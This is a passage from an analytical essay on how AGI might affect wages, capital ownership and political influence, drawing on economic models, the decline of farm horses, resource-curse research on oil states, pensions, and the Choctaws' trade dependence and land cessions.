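Restrepo also argued that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as before it. If a small, representative group of workers set up a zone without AI and produced things exactly as people used to, they would earn the old wages. In a perfectly competitive economy, resources are already where they produce most, so moving these workers into the zone could not raise output. They must therefore produce, and earn, at least as much outside it.

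This result is about total wages, so particular groups can still lose. As long as computers cannot do some essential job, the people who can do it earn a premium because they are scarce. If a software advance suddenly automates the last job that only they could do, their pay drops to the cost of replacing them. If the software is ready early but compute is scarce, the change is gradual, because firms automate a job only once its wages have risen enough to make that worthwhile.

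In an extension of the model, AI also does the research that makes production more efficient. Output then grows at *g*(1 + 1/*β*), where *g* is the growth rate of compute and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and *β* is 2, technology improves by 5 percent a year and output grows by 15 percent. Restrepo's equations imply that wages would grow at the same 5 percent rate as technology, while the labour share would still go to zero. Wages stay level in the simplest version of the model because technology stops improving in that version.

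In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) considered the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that uses no compute, but workers would start from today's partly automated economy, and the remaining steps to full automation could hurt them. Thompson and colleagues noted that wages have fallen in the past when machines mainly took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also doubted that competitive wages would survive if the owners of AI turned their wealth into overwhelming political power.

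They also questioned the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling every input doubles output. The model's only inputs are compute and labour, so it leaves out materials such as rare earth minerals that neither can replace. Restrepo also assumes that compute will keep growing. Thompson and colleagues pointed out that microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips and other parallel processors kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If computing stays expensive, firms may employ people for decades in jobs that machines can do.

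Slow progress in chips would by itself only delay Restrepo's outcome. If compute had a permanent ceiling, however, people would keep some fixed share of income. The commentary raises the possibility of such a ceiling but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Comparative advantage

Economists who expect people to stay employed often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least, even if one of them is better at everything.

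Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or give 4 haircuts, while a barber called Maria can write 1 report or give 2 haircuts. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up 5 reports for each haircut, while Maria gives up only half a report, so she has the comparative advantage in cutting hair. Suppose also that each works ten hours and customers want 24 haircuts.

| | Maria's haircuts | Machine's haircuts | Machine's reports |
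|---|---|---|---|
| Without Maria | 0 | 24 (6 hours) | 80 (4 hours) |
| With Maria | 20 | 4 (1 hour) | 180 (9 hours) |

Maria's ten hours of haircutting free the machine to write 100 more reports, so an hour of her time is worth 10 reports, or half a machine-hour. She earns the value of the machine time she saves, as Restrepo's wage rule predicts. The example also shows why people can earn a wage without having a trade to themselves. Maria can't serve every customer, so the machine cuts hair too, and its costs set the price of a haircut.

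If a report sells for $3, a machine-hour is worth $60 and Maria earns $30 an hour. If firms then build so many machines that the price of a report falls to 10 cents, a machine-hour is worth $2 and Maria earns $1 an hour. Her comparative advantage hasn't changed and employers still want her, but comparative advantage determines only which job she does, not how much it pays. She can live on her new wage only if food and rent have also become about thirty times cheaper.

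In Restrepo's model this cannot happen to workers as a whole. Each additional unit of compute adds the same amount of goods, *A*, no matter how much compute already exists, so compute never loses its value. This holds because he assumes that nothing else runs short.

### When land runs short

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, drops that assumption. He uses a standard production function:

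*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1. Each AGI counts as an extra worker, so building AGIs increases *L*. The wage is what one more worker adds to output.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, output grows about 500-fold, so output per worker and the wage both halve. If they grow a millionfold, the wage falls to a quarter of its original level. With a land exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold expansion would cut the wage to about an eighth. How fast land scarcity lowers wages therefore depends heavily on the land exponent, which nobody knows for an economy run by AGI.

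Better technology raises wages. In the first example, doubling *A* would restore the old wage. Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, since AGIs would also speed up research. But he argues that technology cannot improve for ever. Even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more labour and capital to the same land lowers wages.

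Wages could also fall sooner if firms can copy AGIs faster than they can build factories and railways. With the same exponents, ten times as much labour and no extra capital would cut wages by about 60 percent. Barnett considers this argument incomplete because AGIs would also help build the factories.

He then argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth repeatedly pushed wages down to subsistence, but they couldn't stay below it for long because people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGIs don't need food, so the floor on wages becomes the cost of running an AGI, which may be well below the cost of feeding a person. Food also becomes more expensive if using farmland for computers is more profitable than farming it. This would be a way for robots to outbid people for land, as Moravec feared.

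Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These odds are his own judgement and aren't calculated from the model. The 2045 figure looks high given his view that faster innovation may well outweigh scarcity in the near term. The odds also cover only wages, and he thinks people could live comfortably on investments, state support or charity.

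He and Restrepo make different assumptions about whether anything besides compute and human skill is scarce. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if something else is, because the people in his AI-free zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land. But he replies that AGI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and income from land combined would still rise, so people as a group would not lose because they own the land.

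That second reply is sound, but a tenant would still be worse off, because their wage falls and their rent rises. Both economists have reasoned correctly from their assumptions, but we can't learn from their models whether those assumptions will hold, how scarce land and energy will be in 2060, or who will own them.

### Would people pay for people?

The models discussed so far assume that machines can replace people in everything buyers value. Thompson and colleagues objected that athletes are an exception, since spectators want to see human beings struggle and win. If buyers want humans to provide enough other goods too, labour's share of income might not fall. Philip Trammell explored this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which considers "human-intrinsic" goods, such as live concerts, that people value partly because a human provides them.

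He imagines people whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, *K*, and on human services, *L*:

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

These people don't care much about human services, which can give them at most 1 unit of satisfaction, compared with up to 10 from machine-made goods. But as *K* grows, one more machine-made item is soon worth almost nothing to them, while the supply of human services cannot grow because the number of people is fixed. Prices depend on how much people value one more item. With *L* fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work changes as follows.

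| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In the last row, people have ten times as many machine-made goods as in the first but spend almost nothing on them. Most growth models don't capture this because they treat the economy as making a single product, "output", so one part of it cannot become nearly worthless while another stays valuable.

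Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall. One reason is that things such as minerals, natural beaches and historical artefacts will also stay scarce. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP today, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent. People also compete through lawsuits, advertising and armies, where each side wants more than the other, however much both have. Some wants, such as living longer or doing more good through philanthropy, may never be satisfied.

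Trammell also considers the time that human services take up. Going to a concert takes an evening as well as money. If machines offer most people a more enjoyable evening, those people will not go to the concert even if it is free. Trammell changes his formula so that time spent on human services leaves less time to enjoy machine-made goods, and finds that demand for human services can then drop to zero. Wages could fall to zero in this case, although he thinks the most straightforward models point to rising wages.

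He also doubts that machines would only make more of the same goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented things that no number of horses could replace. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola has fallen from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because other companies kept inventing drinks. Trammell cites a study of the United States by Hubmer (2023), which found that richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. The labour share still fell, because firms kept finding new uses for capital.

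Even competition for status might not help workers. The very rich could compete by hiring large staffs or by owning the most impressive companies, and those who prefer owning companies will tend to end up with most of the wealth.

In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied that human work would disappear only if machine-made goods drew spending away from every human-intensive activity at once. In his example, AI automates 85 percent of the economy, and at least 30 percent of spending on the rest goes to human labour. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. He adds that rising incomes, more than changing prices, have driven the long shift in spending towards services. In experiments he cites, people were willing to pay 44 percent more for human-made artwork if others could not have it, and 21 percent more for AI-generated artwork.

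The experiments support the idea that people value human work for its own sake, but their subjects had never lived with machine-made alternatives as good as those Trammell has in mind. The 4.5 percent figure is a lower bound only if the 15 percent persists, which Trammell disputes. He also says that a labour share stable at under 5 percent would have much the same consequences for inequality and influence as a share of zero, so the two positions are closer than they seem. If the labour share fell from 60 percent to 4.5 percent, an economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold before total wages passed their present level.

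### Horses and tractors

Machines have already taken over almost all the economic work of one large population, the horses and mules that Americans used to plough fields, haul goods and carry passengers. The best single data series is in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*, which gives the number of horses, mules, asses and burros on farms.

| Year | Animals on farms (millions) |
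|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1860 | 7.4 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 2.9 |

Other counts differ because they cover different animals. Albrecht gives a peak of 27.3 million for 1920, apparently including animals kept off farms, but compares it with roughly 3 million farm animals in 1960. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) lists 19.8 million horses on farms in 1920, excluding mules, and another 1.7 million off farms. The number off farms had fallen by nearly half from 3.2 million in 1910, while the farm total was still rising.

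For most of the nineteenth century, new machines increased the demand for horses. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, points out that railways replaced horses on long journeys but carried so many more people and goods that the extra short trips to and from stations more than made up for the lost work. People predicted that canals, railways and bicycles would make horses obsolete, and for decades they were wrong. Trucks, tractors and better roads then replaced horses in nearly all their work, and after that economic growth no longer created work for them.

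Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, thought machines could displace workers as tractors had displaced horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to show why output per worker is an odd measure of labour productivity. If tractors replace some of a farm's horses each year and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises. In 1982 he wrote that human labour had always been the "principal factor of production" and might not remain so (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). A passage reproduced by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) directly compares workers with horses and states that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Economists often dismiss the comparison because human work has not collapsed in the four decades since, but in 1900 there was equally good evidence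 for dismissing worries about horses.

Horses kept a comparative advantage in some farm work after tractors arrived, but it didn't save them. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that American farmers still used them for light equipment and on small plots of cotton and tobacco. In 1956, horses pulled the planters on about 12 percent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters. But two thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days that year. A horse has to eat every day, so a farmer who keeps one for its work loses money unless that work is worth more than its keep. Tractors made the work worth less, cutting operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs in a 1943 study of the South. They also let farmers put the land that had grown horse feed to more profitable use.

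This last point makes the horses a fair test of the two wage models. By Restrepo's argument, a team of horses on a tractor-free farm could still have produced as much as before, so horses should have kept their value. Their value fell for the reason Barnett describes. Horses needed land and the farmer's time, which were both scarce, and tractors made better use of them.

Albrecht's main reply is that people, unlike horses, have other work to go to. When machines make something cheaper, buyers spend the savings on something else, and that usually employs someone. As manufactured goods became cheaper, Americans moved their spending to services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers. In the industries that buy the most software, workers receive 67 percent of the value produced, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. People, unlike horses, can also use the new machines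 themselves.

This is good evidence about machines that do part of the work, but horses also prospered alongside railways, which did only part of the work. People are far more adaptable than horses, so their good period should last longer. It would end only if machines learned new jobs as quickly and cheaply as people do, as AGI by definition would. Albrecht also makes his case easier by defining the horse outcome as demand for human labour falling to zero. Demand for horses didn't fall that far, since nearly 3 million were still on farms in 1959. An 88 percent fall in demand for human work wouldn't meet his definition, but it would still be a disaster.

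A related reply is that AI will not be equally superior at everything. If it is a thousand times better than people at programming but only twice as good at cutting hair, people can specialise in cutting hair, whereas horses had no such work to turn to when engines replaced them. Specialising raises what people produce, as it did for Maria, but it doesn't guarantee their pay. If a second machine costs less to run than Maria costs to feed, an employer gains nothing by hiring her at a wage she can live on.

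The most important difference between people and the horses that tractors replaced is that people can own property. Horses received no share of what the tractors produced and had no money to spend on one another's services. Their owners decided how many to breed and what to do with the ones they no longer needed. In 1956, about half of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms went to slaughter, mostly for dog and cat food. People can own the machines, vote to tax them, and spend the proceeds on one another's work. This would let them live well even if wages fell below subsistence, but only if they hold property or can count on a share of someone else's.

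## Income and influence without work: investors, oil states and pensioners

Many people already live without working. Investors live on income from what they own, pensioners on savings and taxes, and some citizens of oil states on what their government earns abroad. If machines did all the paid work, everybody would have to live in one of these ways. Whether they could depends mostly on who owns the machines and who can tax the owners. A government can also pay people generously and still ignore them, so an income would not guarantee them a say in public affairs.

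### Living on capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) describes an economy in which nearly all income comes from property. Philip Trammell is the economist who modelled the demand for human services, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, so their fortunes keep growing until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks them up.

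Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. When the rich accumulate capital, each extra machine earns less than the one before, and workers earn more because they have more equipment. Similarly, if a few families own all the wells in a desert and keep digging more, the price of water eventually falls faster than the quantity rises, so the families' combined income drops and everyone else gets cheap water.

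The evidence for this view is strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is what limits production.

Robots that could do any job wouldn't need people to work with them, so an extra robot would stay useful however many there were, like extra compute in Restrepo's model. Accumulating capital would then no longer reduce inequality by raising wages. Suppose two families each own 100, and capital earns 10 percent a year. One family reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests half. After a century the first owns about 550,000 and the second about 13,000, which gives the first 98 percent of their combined wealth. The second family is still 130 times richer than it was, while a third family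 that started with nothing and can't earn a wage still has nothing.

Many households would start like the third family. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 about 42 percent held no shares. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of households owned 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. The poorer half's wealth is mostly in their homes, and a cheap house doesn't become more productive as the number of robots grows. Small investors also usually can't buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

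Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns, it would keep rising.

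### Taxing the owners

Their remedy is a worldwide tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. It has to be worldwide because owners can move their investments, and full automation would make moving easier, since a factory that needs no skilled workers can go anywhere. Faster growth would also speed up the shift. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the other. At 100 percent, it takes a year at most.

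Land can't be moved to escape a tax, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that. Trammell and Patel see more promise in taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. Around half of inherited wealth is money people had meant to spend before they died, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving less than other taxes on capital would.

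The economist Brian Albrecht, who had also disputed the comparison between workers and horses, raised two objections. First, Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argued that labour's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero. If people keep some value as workers, the share goes to zero only if capital grows without limit, and people go on adding capital only while

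return on one more machine > depreciation + return that savers require

Fast progress in AI raises depreciation, because last year's machines become obsolete. If depreciation is 30 percent a year and savers want a 3 percent return, accumulation stops if new machines ever earn less than 33 percent a year, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80 percent of income.

This fairly corrects the claim that approximately everything would go to the owners of capital, but labour's share would still have fallen by half or more. The 33 percent hurdle may also be easier to clear than it sounds, since Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent, at least until land or energy runs short.

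Albrecht's second objection is that workers would end up paying the capital tax. Suppose savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the government takes half of all returns. Investments must then earn 8 percent before tax, so firms build fewer machines, workers have less equipment and wages fall. A worldwide agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

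This is a serious problem while most people live on wages. It matters much less once wages have nearly vanished, because people then have little to lose from lower wages and may gain a great deal from a transfer. The main drawback at that point is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. They also mention a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally. This would not discourage saving, because it taxes spending at the same rate whenever it happens, but it would leave the ownership of capital as concentrated as before.

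The choice of tax therefore depends on its purpose. If the aim is only to give everyone an income, a consumption tax does this and slows growth less. Trammell and Patel say the state could go further by owning all the capital and sharing the proceeds equally. They prefer to spread ownership because they want to spread power as well as income.

### Whether property would last

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also expected people to keep paying for one another's company and creations, which is the argument for human-intrinsic goods. He found it odd to assume that such powerful AI would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025.

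His first point overlooks that robots able to feed everyone will do so only if whoever directs them wants it, and people with no money can't give the robots' owners a commercial reason. His point about property law is harder to answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made it the centre of his criticism in *Dos Capital*. He agreed that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from their premises, but listed several premises they had left unstated. The unstated premises were that people survive, remain the main owners of capital and can still make sensible decisions about it in a world of much cleverer machines, and that everyone goes on respecting private property indefinitely, however large the holdings become.

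Zvi pointed out that AI systems would probably make the best investors. If the law let them own property, they would end up with most of the capital without breaking any rules. If it didn't, they would find it hard to do business, and the legal system would have less and less to do with how the economy worked. He added that wealthy groups with little power have often lost their wealth.

Ownership depends on other people honouring it. A shareholder gets her dividend because the company pays it, and a court would make the company pay if it refused. Governments have had practical reasons to protect owners, who ran businesses, paid taxes and lent to the state. But if an heir's machines manage themselves, a government could get everything she offers by taking the machines. Idle landowners have still kept their estates for centuries, partly because governments that seize one person's property frighten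 everyone else out of investing. That reason weakens if a government can own the machines and have them do the investing.

Taxing the greatest fortunes while keeping small savers secure requires a government strong enough to take property from the most powerful people in the world, but restrained enough to stop there. Democracies have managed both to some extent, so much depends on whether democracy would survive.

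Trammell and Patel think it could. They argue that voters would find it easier to redistribute than they do now, because there would be no need to reward hard work and people tend to resent inherited wealth more than earnings. They suggest that voters could stay in charge because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. Technology may spread destructive power widely, and they hope society could arrange for ordinary people to have just enough of it to demand a hearing. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

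Jan Kulveit, who has argued that people are safe partly because institutions need them, replied in a comment on the essay that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if ordinary people could do enormous damage, a government would have a strong reason to watch them closely or reduce their numbers. This seems right, and it makes the gym a poor comparison, because governments have no such reason to fear citizens getting fit.

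Zvi fears the loss of power but is fairly relaxed about inequality. He would be happy with a thousand times his present wealth even if others owned galaxies. He thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. If an economy produces 1,000 and needs 10 to keep everyone alive, a 1 percent tax covers that need. But once the recipients have no leverage, he regards any such payment as charity, whether it comes from a government or a donor. Charity can be generous and last a long time, but the giver can stop it.

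### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are more pessimistic about those who would provide the income. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argued that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people make them money, as workers or taxpayers, and people can affect whether they stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A technology firm that is short of programmers, for example, gives them free meals and does their laundry.

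Drago and Laine compare what happens once AI does the work with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. Many such countries are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource and therefore don't need a productive population to tax. On this view, parents might still want human teachers, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for schools.

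They suggest watching where governments get their money, because depending on AI companies as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil would be a sign that the curse had begun. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to train people for other work, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. They also doubt that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would survive competition between countries, because a state that taxed AI firms to fund one could fall behind a state that didn't.

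Oil states do not all behave alike, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, had autocratic rulers who stayed for decades, and received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

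Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so a need for tax revenue can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers buy support with public services when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. This explanation fits Drago and Laine's second reason better than their first, and they accept that it applies to most Gulf monarchies. They don't expect the threat of revolt to help people against governments with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones.

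### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The comparison between AI and oil relies on statistical evidence that scholars have long disputed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the classic study by the political scientist Michael Ross, used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, counting each country in each year as one observation. Ross tested whether states with more oil were less democratic than others after allowing for factors such as income.

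He found that they were. According to Developing World Politics' *The Paradox of Plenty and Democracy* (2012), the effect held outside the Middle East and even where oil exports were fairly small, and it was especially strong in poor countries. Other minerals had a similar effect. Ross found tentative support for several explanations, including the rentier effect that Drago and Laine rely on. Another explanation proposed in the same literature is that oil revenue pays for the police and soldiers who keep opponents from organising.

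Pooling data from different countries can mislead because countries with oil may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to oil. Suppose one country never finds oil and scores 8 out of 10 for democracy throughout. A second finds oil halfway through the period and scores 2 both before and after. The years with oil have an average score of 2 and the years without it an average of 6, so oil appears to lower the score by 4 points, even though the second country's score didn't change when it found oil.

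In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo criticised earlier work and used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. They used country fixed effects to remove lasting differences between countries and year fixed effects to remove worldwide trends. With these controls, they found no evidence that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy or made transitions to democracy less complete.

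Their method has a weakness too, because the second country might have become a democracy if it had not found oil, and its unchanged score of 2 would hide that loss. Year effects correct for this only if the country would otherwise have followed the worldwide trend. The long period also mixes different arrangements, because for much of it foreign companies controlled the oil and kept a large part of the profit. Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis in *The Big Oil Change* and argued that it does show a negative link between oil and democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry and took the profits for themselves.

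If that is correct, it supports Drago and Laine, since the important factor would be money that reaches rulers without passing through their people. But the link is a tendency with large exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning on Latin America, where countries with oil have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil have been more likely to become democracies.

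The institutions a country had before the money arrived seem to explain some of the variation. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Masi et al. (2024) similarly found that income from concentrated resources such as oil tends to weaken a government's ability to raise other taxes, but not where institutions constrain the executive. In a later review of the evidence, which Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* summarises, Ross concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Oil thus seems more likely to keep autocrats in power than to bring down democracies, which is mildly encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI arrives.

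### Norway and Oman

Norway shows how well oil money can serve a population. Its government invests the proceeds in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant, and Norwegians elect the government that controls it. Oil also greatly improved health and public services in Oman, but Omanis could not vote out the sultan who ruled them. Their position was close to relative disempowerment, in which people live better while losing influence or failing to gain any.

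The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who has advised his country's finance ministry, attributes much of Norway's success with oil to the institutions it already had. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that monitored them. Countries with similar institutions might handle income from AI equally well, and these include several where companies are building advanced AI.

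Norway is a weaker test than it looks, though, because the country has always needed its people despite the oil. About 70 percent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, mainly workers and the firms that employ them. Norwegians also staff the ministries and the army. Their democracy has shown that it can control a large unearned income while its citizens are still needed for nearly everything else.

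The Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their citizens' work, since foreigners do most private-sector jobs there. These workers are a modern example of people who are needed but have little influence, because employers can replace any one of them and governments can send them home.

### Pensioners

Pensioners in rich democracies are the best evidence that people can live well and keep political influence after others no longer need their work. They can't put pressure on governments by striking, yet governments pay them large sums for decades, and politicians who propose cutting those sums take a considerable risk. Pensioners' influence comes from the vote, which counts the same whether or not the voter produces anything.

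Unlike today's pensioners, people without work in an automated economy would be the majority, so they could outvote the owners of the machines at every election. The owners might also find it easy to be generous, since a small share of a vast output would be enough to support everyone else.

But pensioners have allies who might not exist in such an economy. A 40-year-old worker who votes for decent pensions is voting partly for her own, since she expects to grow old. The state pension may also save her from supporting her parents. The owner of a thousand robots may fear losing them all, but he doesn't expect to. Pensioners can also argue that they paid in while they worked, which people who had never had a chance to work could not, although they could still claim a share as citizens.

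Rich democracies also support people who have been severely disabled from birth and will never be able to work. Self-interest doesn't fully explain this, because healthy taxpayers know they will never be in that group. But the group is small, so supporting it costs each taxpayer little. It is therefore hard to infer how owners would treat nearly everyone else, particularly if they came to see that support as a choice between other people's comfort and their own plans.

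Pensions also depend on work more directly. In a pay-as-you-go system, taxes on today's wages pay today's pensions. If there are three workers to each pensioner and each worker pays a fifth of a wage, the pensioner gets three fifths of a wage. If wages vanish, the pension vanishes too, until the government finds something else to tax. Private pensions start from wages as well. As Trammell and Patel describe it, young people save part of their pay, and by the time they retire, their accumulated capital is raising the next generation's pay. Under full automation, a young person who inherits nothing has no pay to save from.

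Trammell and Patel therefore expect the old to become much richer than the young, unless parents start handing over their money earlier. The usual roles would then be reversed, with younger people asking for support from older people, who would hold the capital. Parents generally want to help their children, so young people whose parents own capital could expect some support.

The power of pensioners' votes also depends on other people's work. Their votes count because clerks tally the ballots honestly, ministers leave office when they lose, and soldiers would refuse to help a defeated government stay in power. Most of today's clerks and soldiers have elderly parents and hope to draw a pension themselves. A government that had automated their jobs could ignore an election without their cooperation.

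## Peoples who came to depend on trade with stronger societies

Unlike pensioners, who help to elect the governments they depend on, the peoples who traded with European empires came to depend on foreigners, many of whom wanted their land. Carvalho calls the "cultural devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism" the closest precedent for the collapse he fears from AI, although he qualifies this with "possibly" later in the same paper. Many of these societies lost the ability to keep up work, rituals and gatherings that they had practised for thousands of years. Carvalho sees a similar danger if young people give up learning what machines can already do.

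He mentions "technological disruption" as one cause, but colonial governments inflicted all the particular harms he lists. They confiscated land, took children, and attacked religious rites, hunting, fishing and political institutions. A people could suffer all of these without ever having bought foreign goods. The comparison is informative about dependence only where needing foreign goods did harm by itself, or made it easier for others to do harm. That is hard to establish, because traders, epidemics, soldiers and settlers often arrived within a few decades of one another.

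### Deerskins, debt and land

The Choctaws, who lived in what is now Mississippi and western Alabama, are the best-known case. *The Roots of Dependency* (Richard White, 1983) described how they, the Pawnees and the Navajos lost the ability to support themselves. Earlier historians had mostly attributed this loss to American military force. According to a blog review, *Book Review* (2007), White blamed the market, but he thought politics, culture and the environment also played a part and the outcome was not inevitable.

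Trade with the French began well for the Choctaws. Colonists settled in Louisiana in 1699 and offered guns, ammunition, cloth and metal goods for deerskins, which Choctaw hunters could get easily. But guns needed powder and shot, and cloth wore out, so each purchase led to others. In 1778 a Choctaw leader called Red Captain told British officials that "powder and ball do not grow upon trees" (Stephen Van Hoak, *The Poor Red Man and the Great Father*, 2003).

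The French also needed the Choctaws as allies against the British, and gave them guns and other goods as presents. In 1729, the year British traders arrived, a chief named Patlaco complained to a French official that a French trader gave only twenty bullets for a deerskin, half what the British gave. Playing the two powers against each other, which historians call the play-off system, got the Choctaws better prices and more presents for decades. *From Power to Profit*, a dissertation on the lower Mississippi valley between 1763 and 1803, found that the guns and powder given as diplomatic presents in effect subsidised the production of deerskins.

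France gave up its North American territory in 1763, and British officials tried to replace presents with ordinary trade. In White's account, dependence then became destructive. Traders sold liquor, and because demand for it was less limited than demand for guns, hunters killed more and more deer to pay for it. As deer ran short, the Choctaws fought their neighbours for hunting grounds. Greg O'Brien explains in *Mushulatubbee and Choctaw Removal* (2001) that by the early 1800s they had to hunt west of the Mississippi River and their debts to traders were growing.

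Debt had not always been a serious weakness. In the 1760s, when the British withheld presents, Choctaw warriors robbed traders and refused to pay what they owed, and local British officials feared an uprising. The British needed the Choctaws' friendship, so they couldn't press them very hard for payment. By 1803 the Americans needed that friendship much less, and President Thomas Jefferson described a use for the debts in a private letter to the governor of Indiana Territory, *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison* (1803). The government would be "glad to see the good & influential individuals among them run in debt" (Monticello's *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*), because people who owed more than they could pay became willing to give up land.

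Jefferson also planned to have government trading houses sell goods at cost. Private traders needed a profit, so they would have to withdraw. Customers would get lower prices but lose their other suppliers.

The Choctaws gave up land on these terms two years later. Panton, Leslie & Co., a trading house that had run most of the trade for the Spanish, claimed $46,000 from them and asked the United States to let it take land in payment. According to American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*, the government refused but was willing to take the land itself and supply the cash. The treaty, reproduced in Oklahoma State University's *A Treaty of Limits*, gave $50,500 for a broad strip of southern Choctaw country. Of this, $48,000 was for debts to traders and damage Choctaws had done to other people's property, and $2,500 went to an interpreter. The nation also received $3,000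 worth of goods a year. Three leading chiefs got $500 each, plus $150 a year while they held office.

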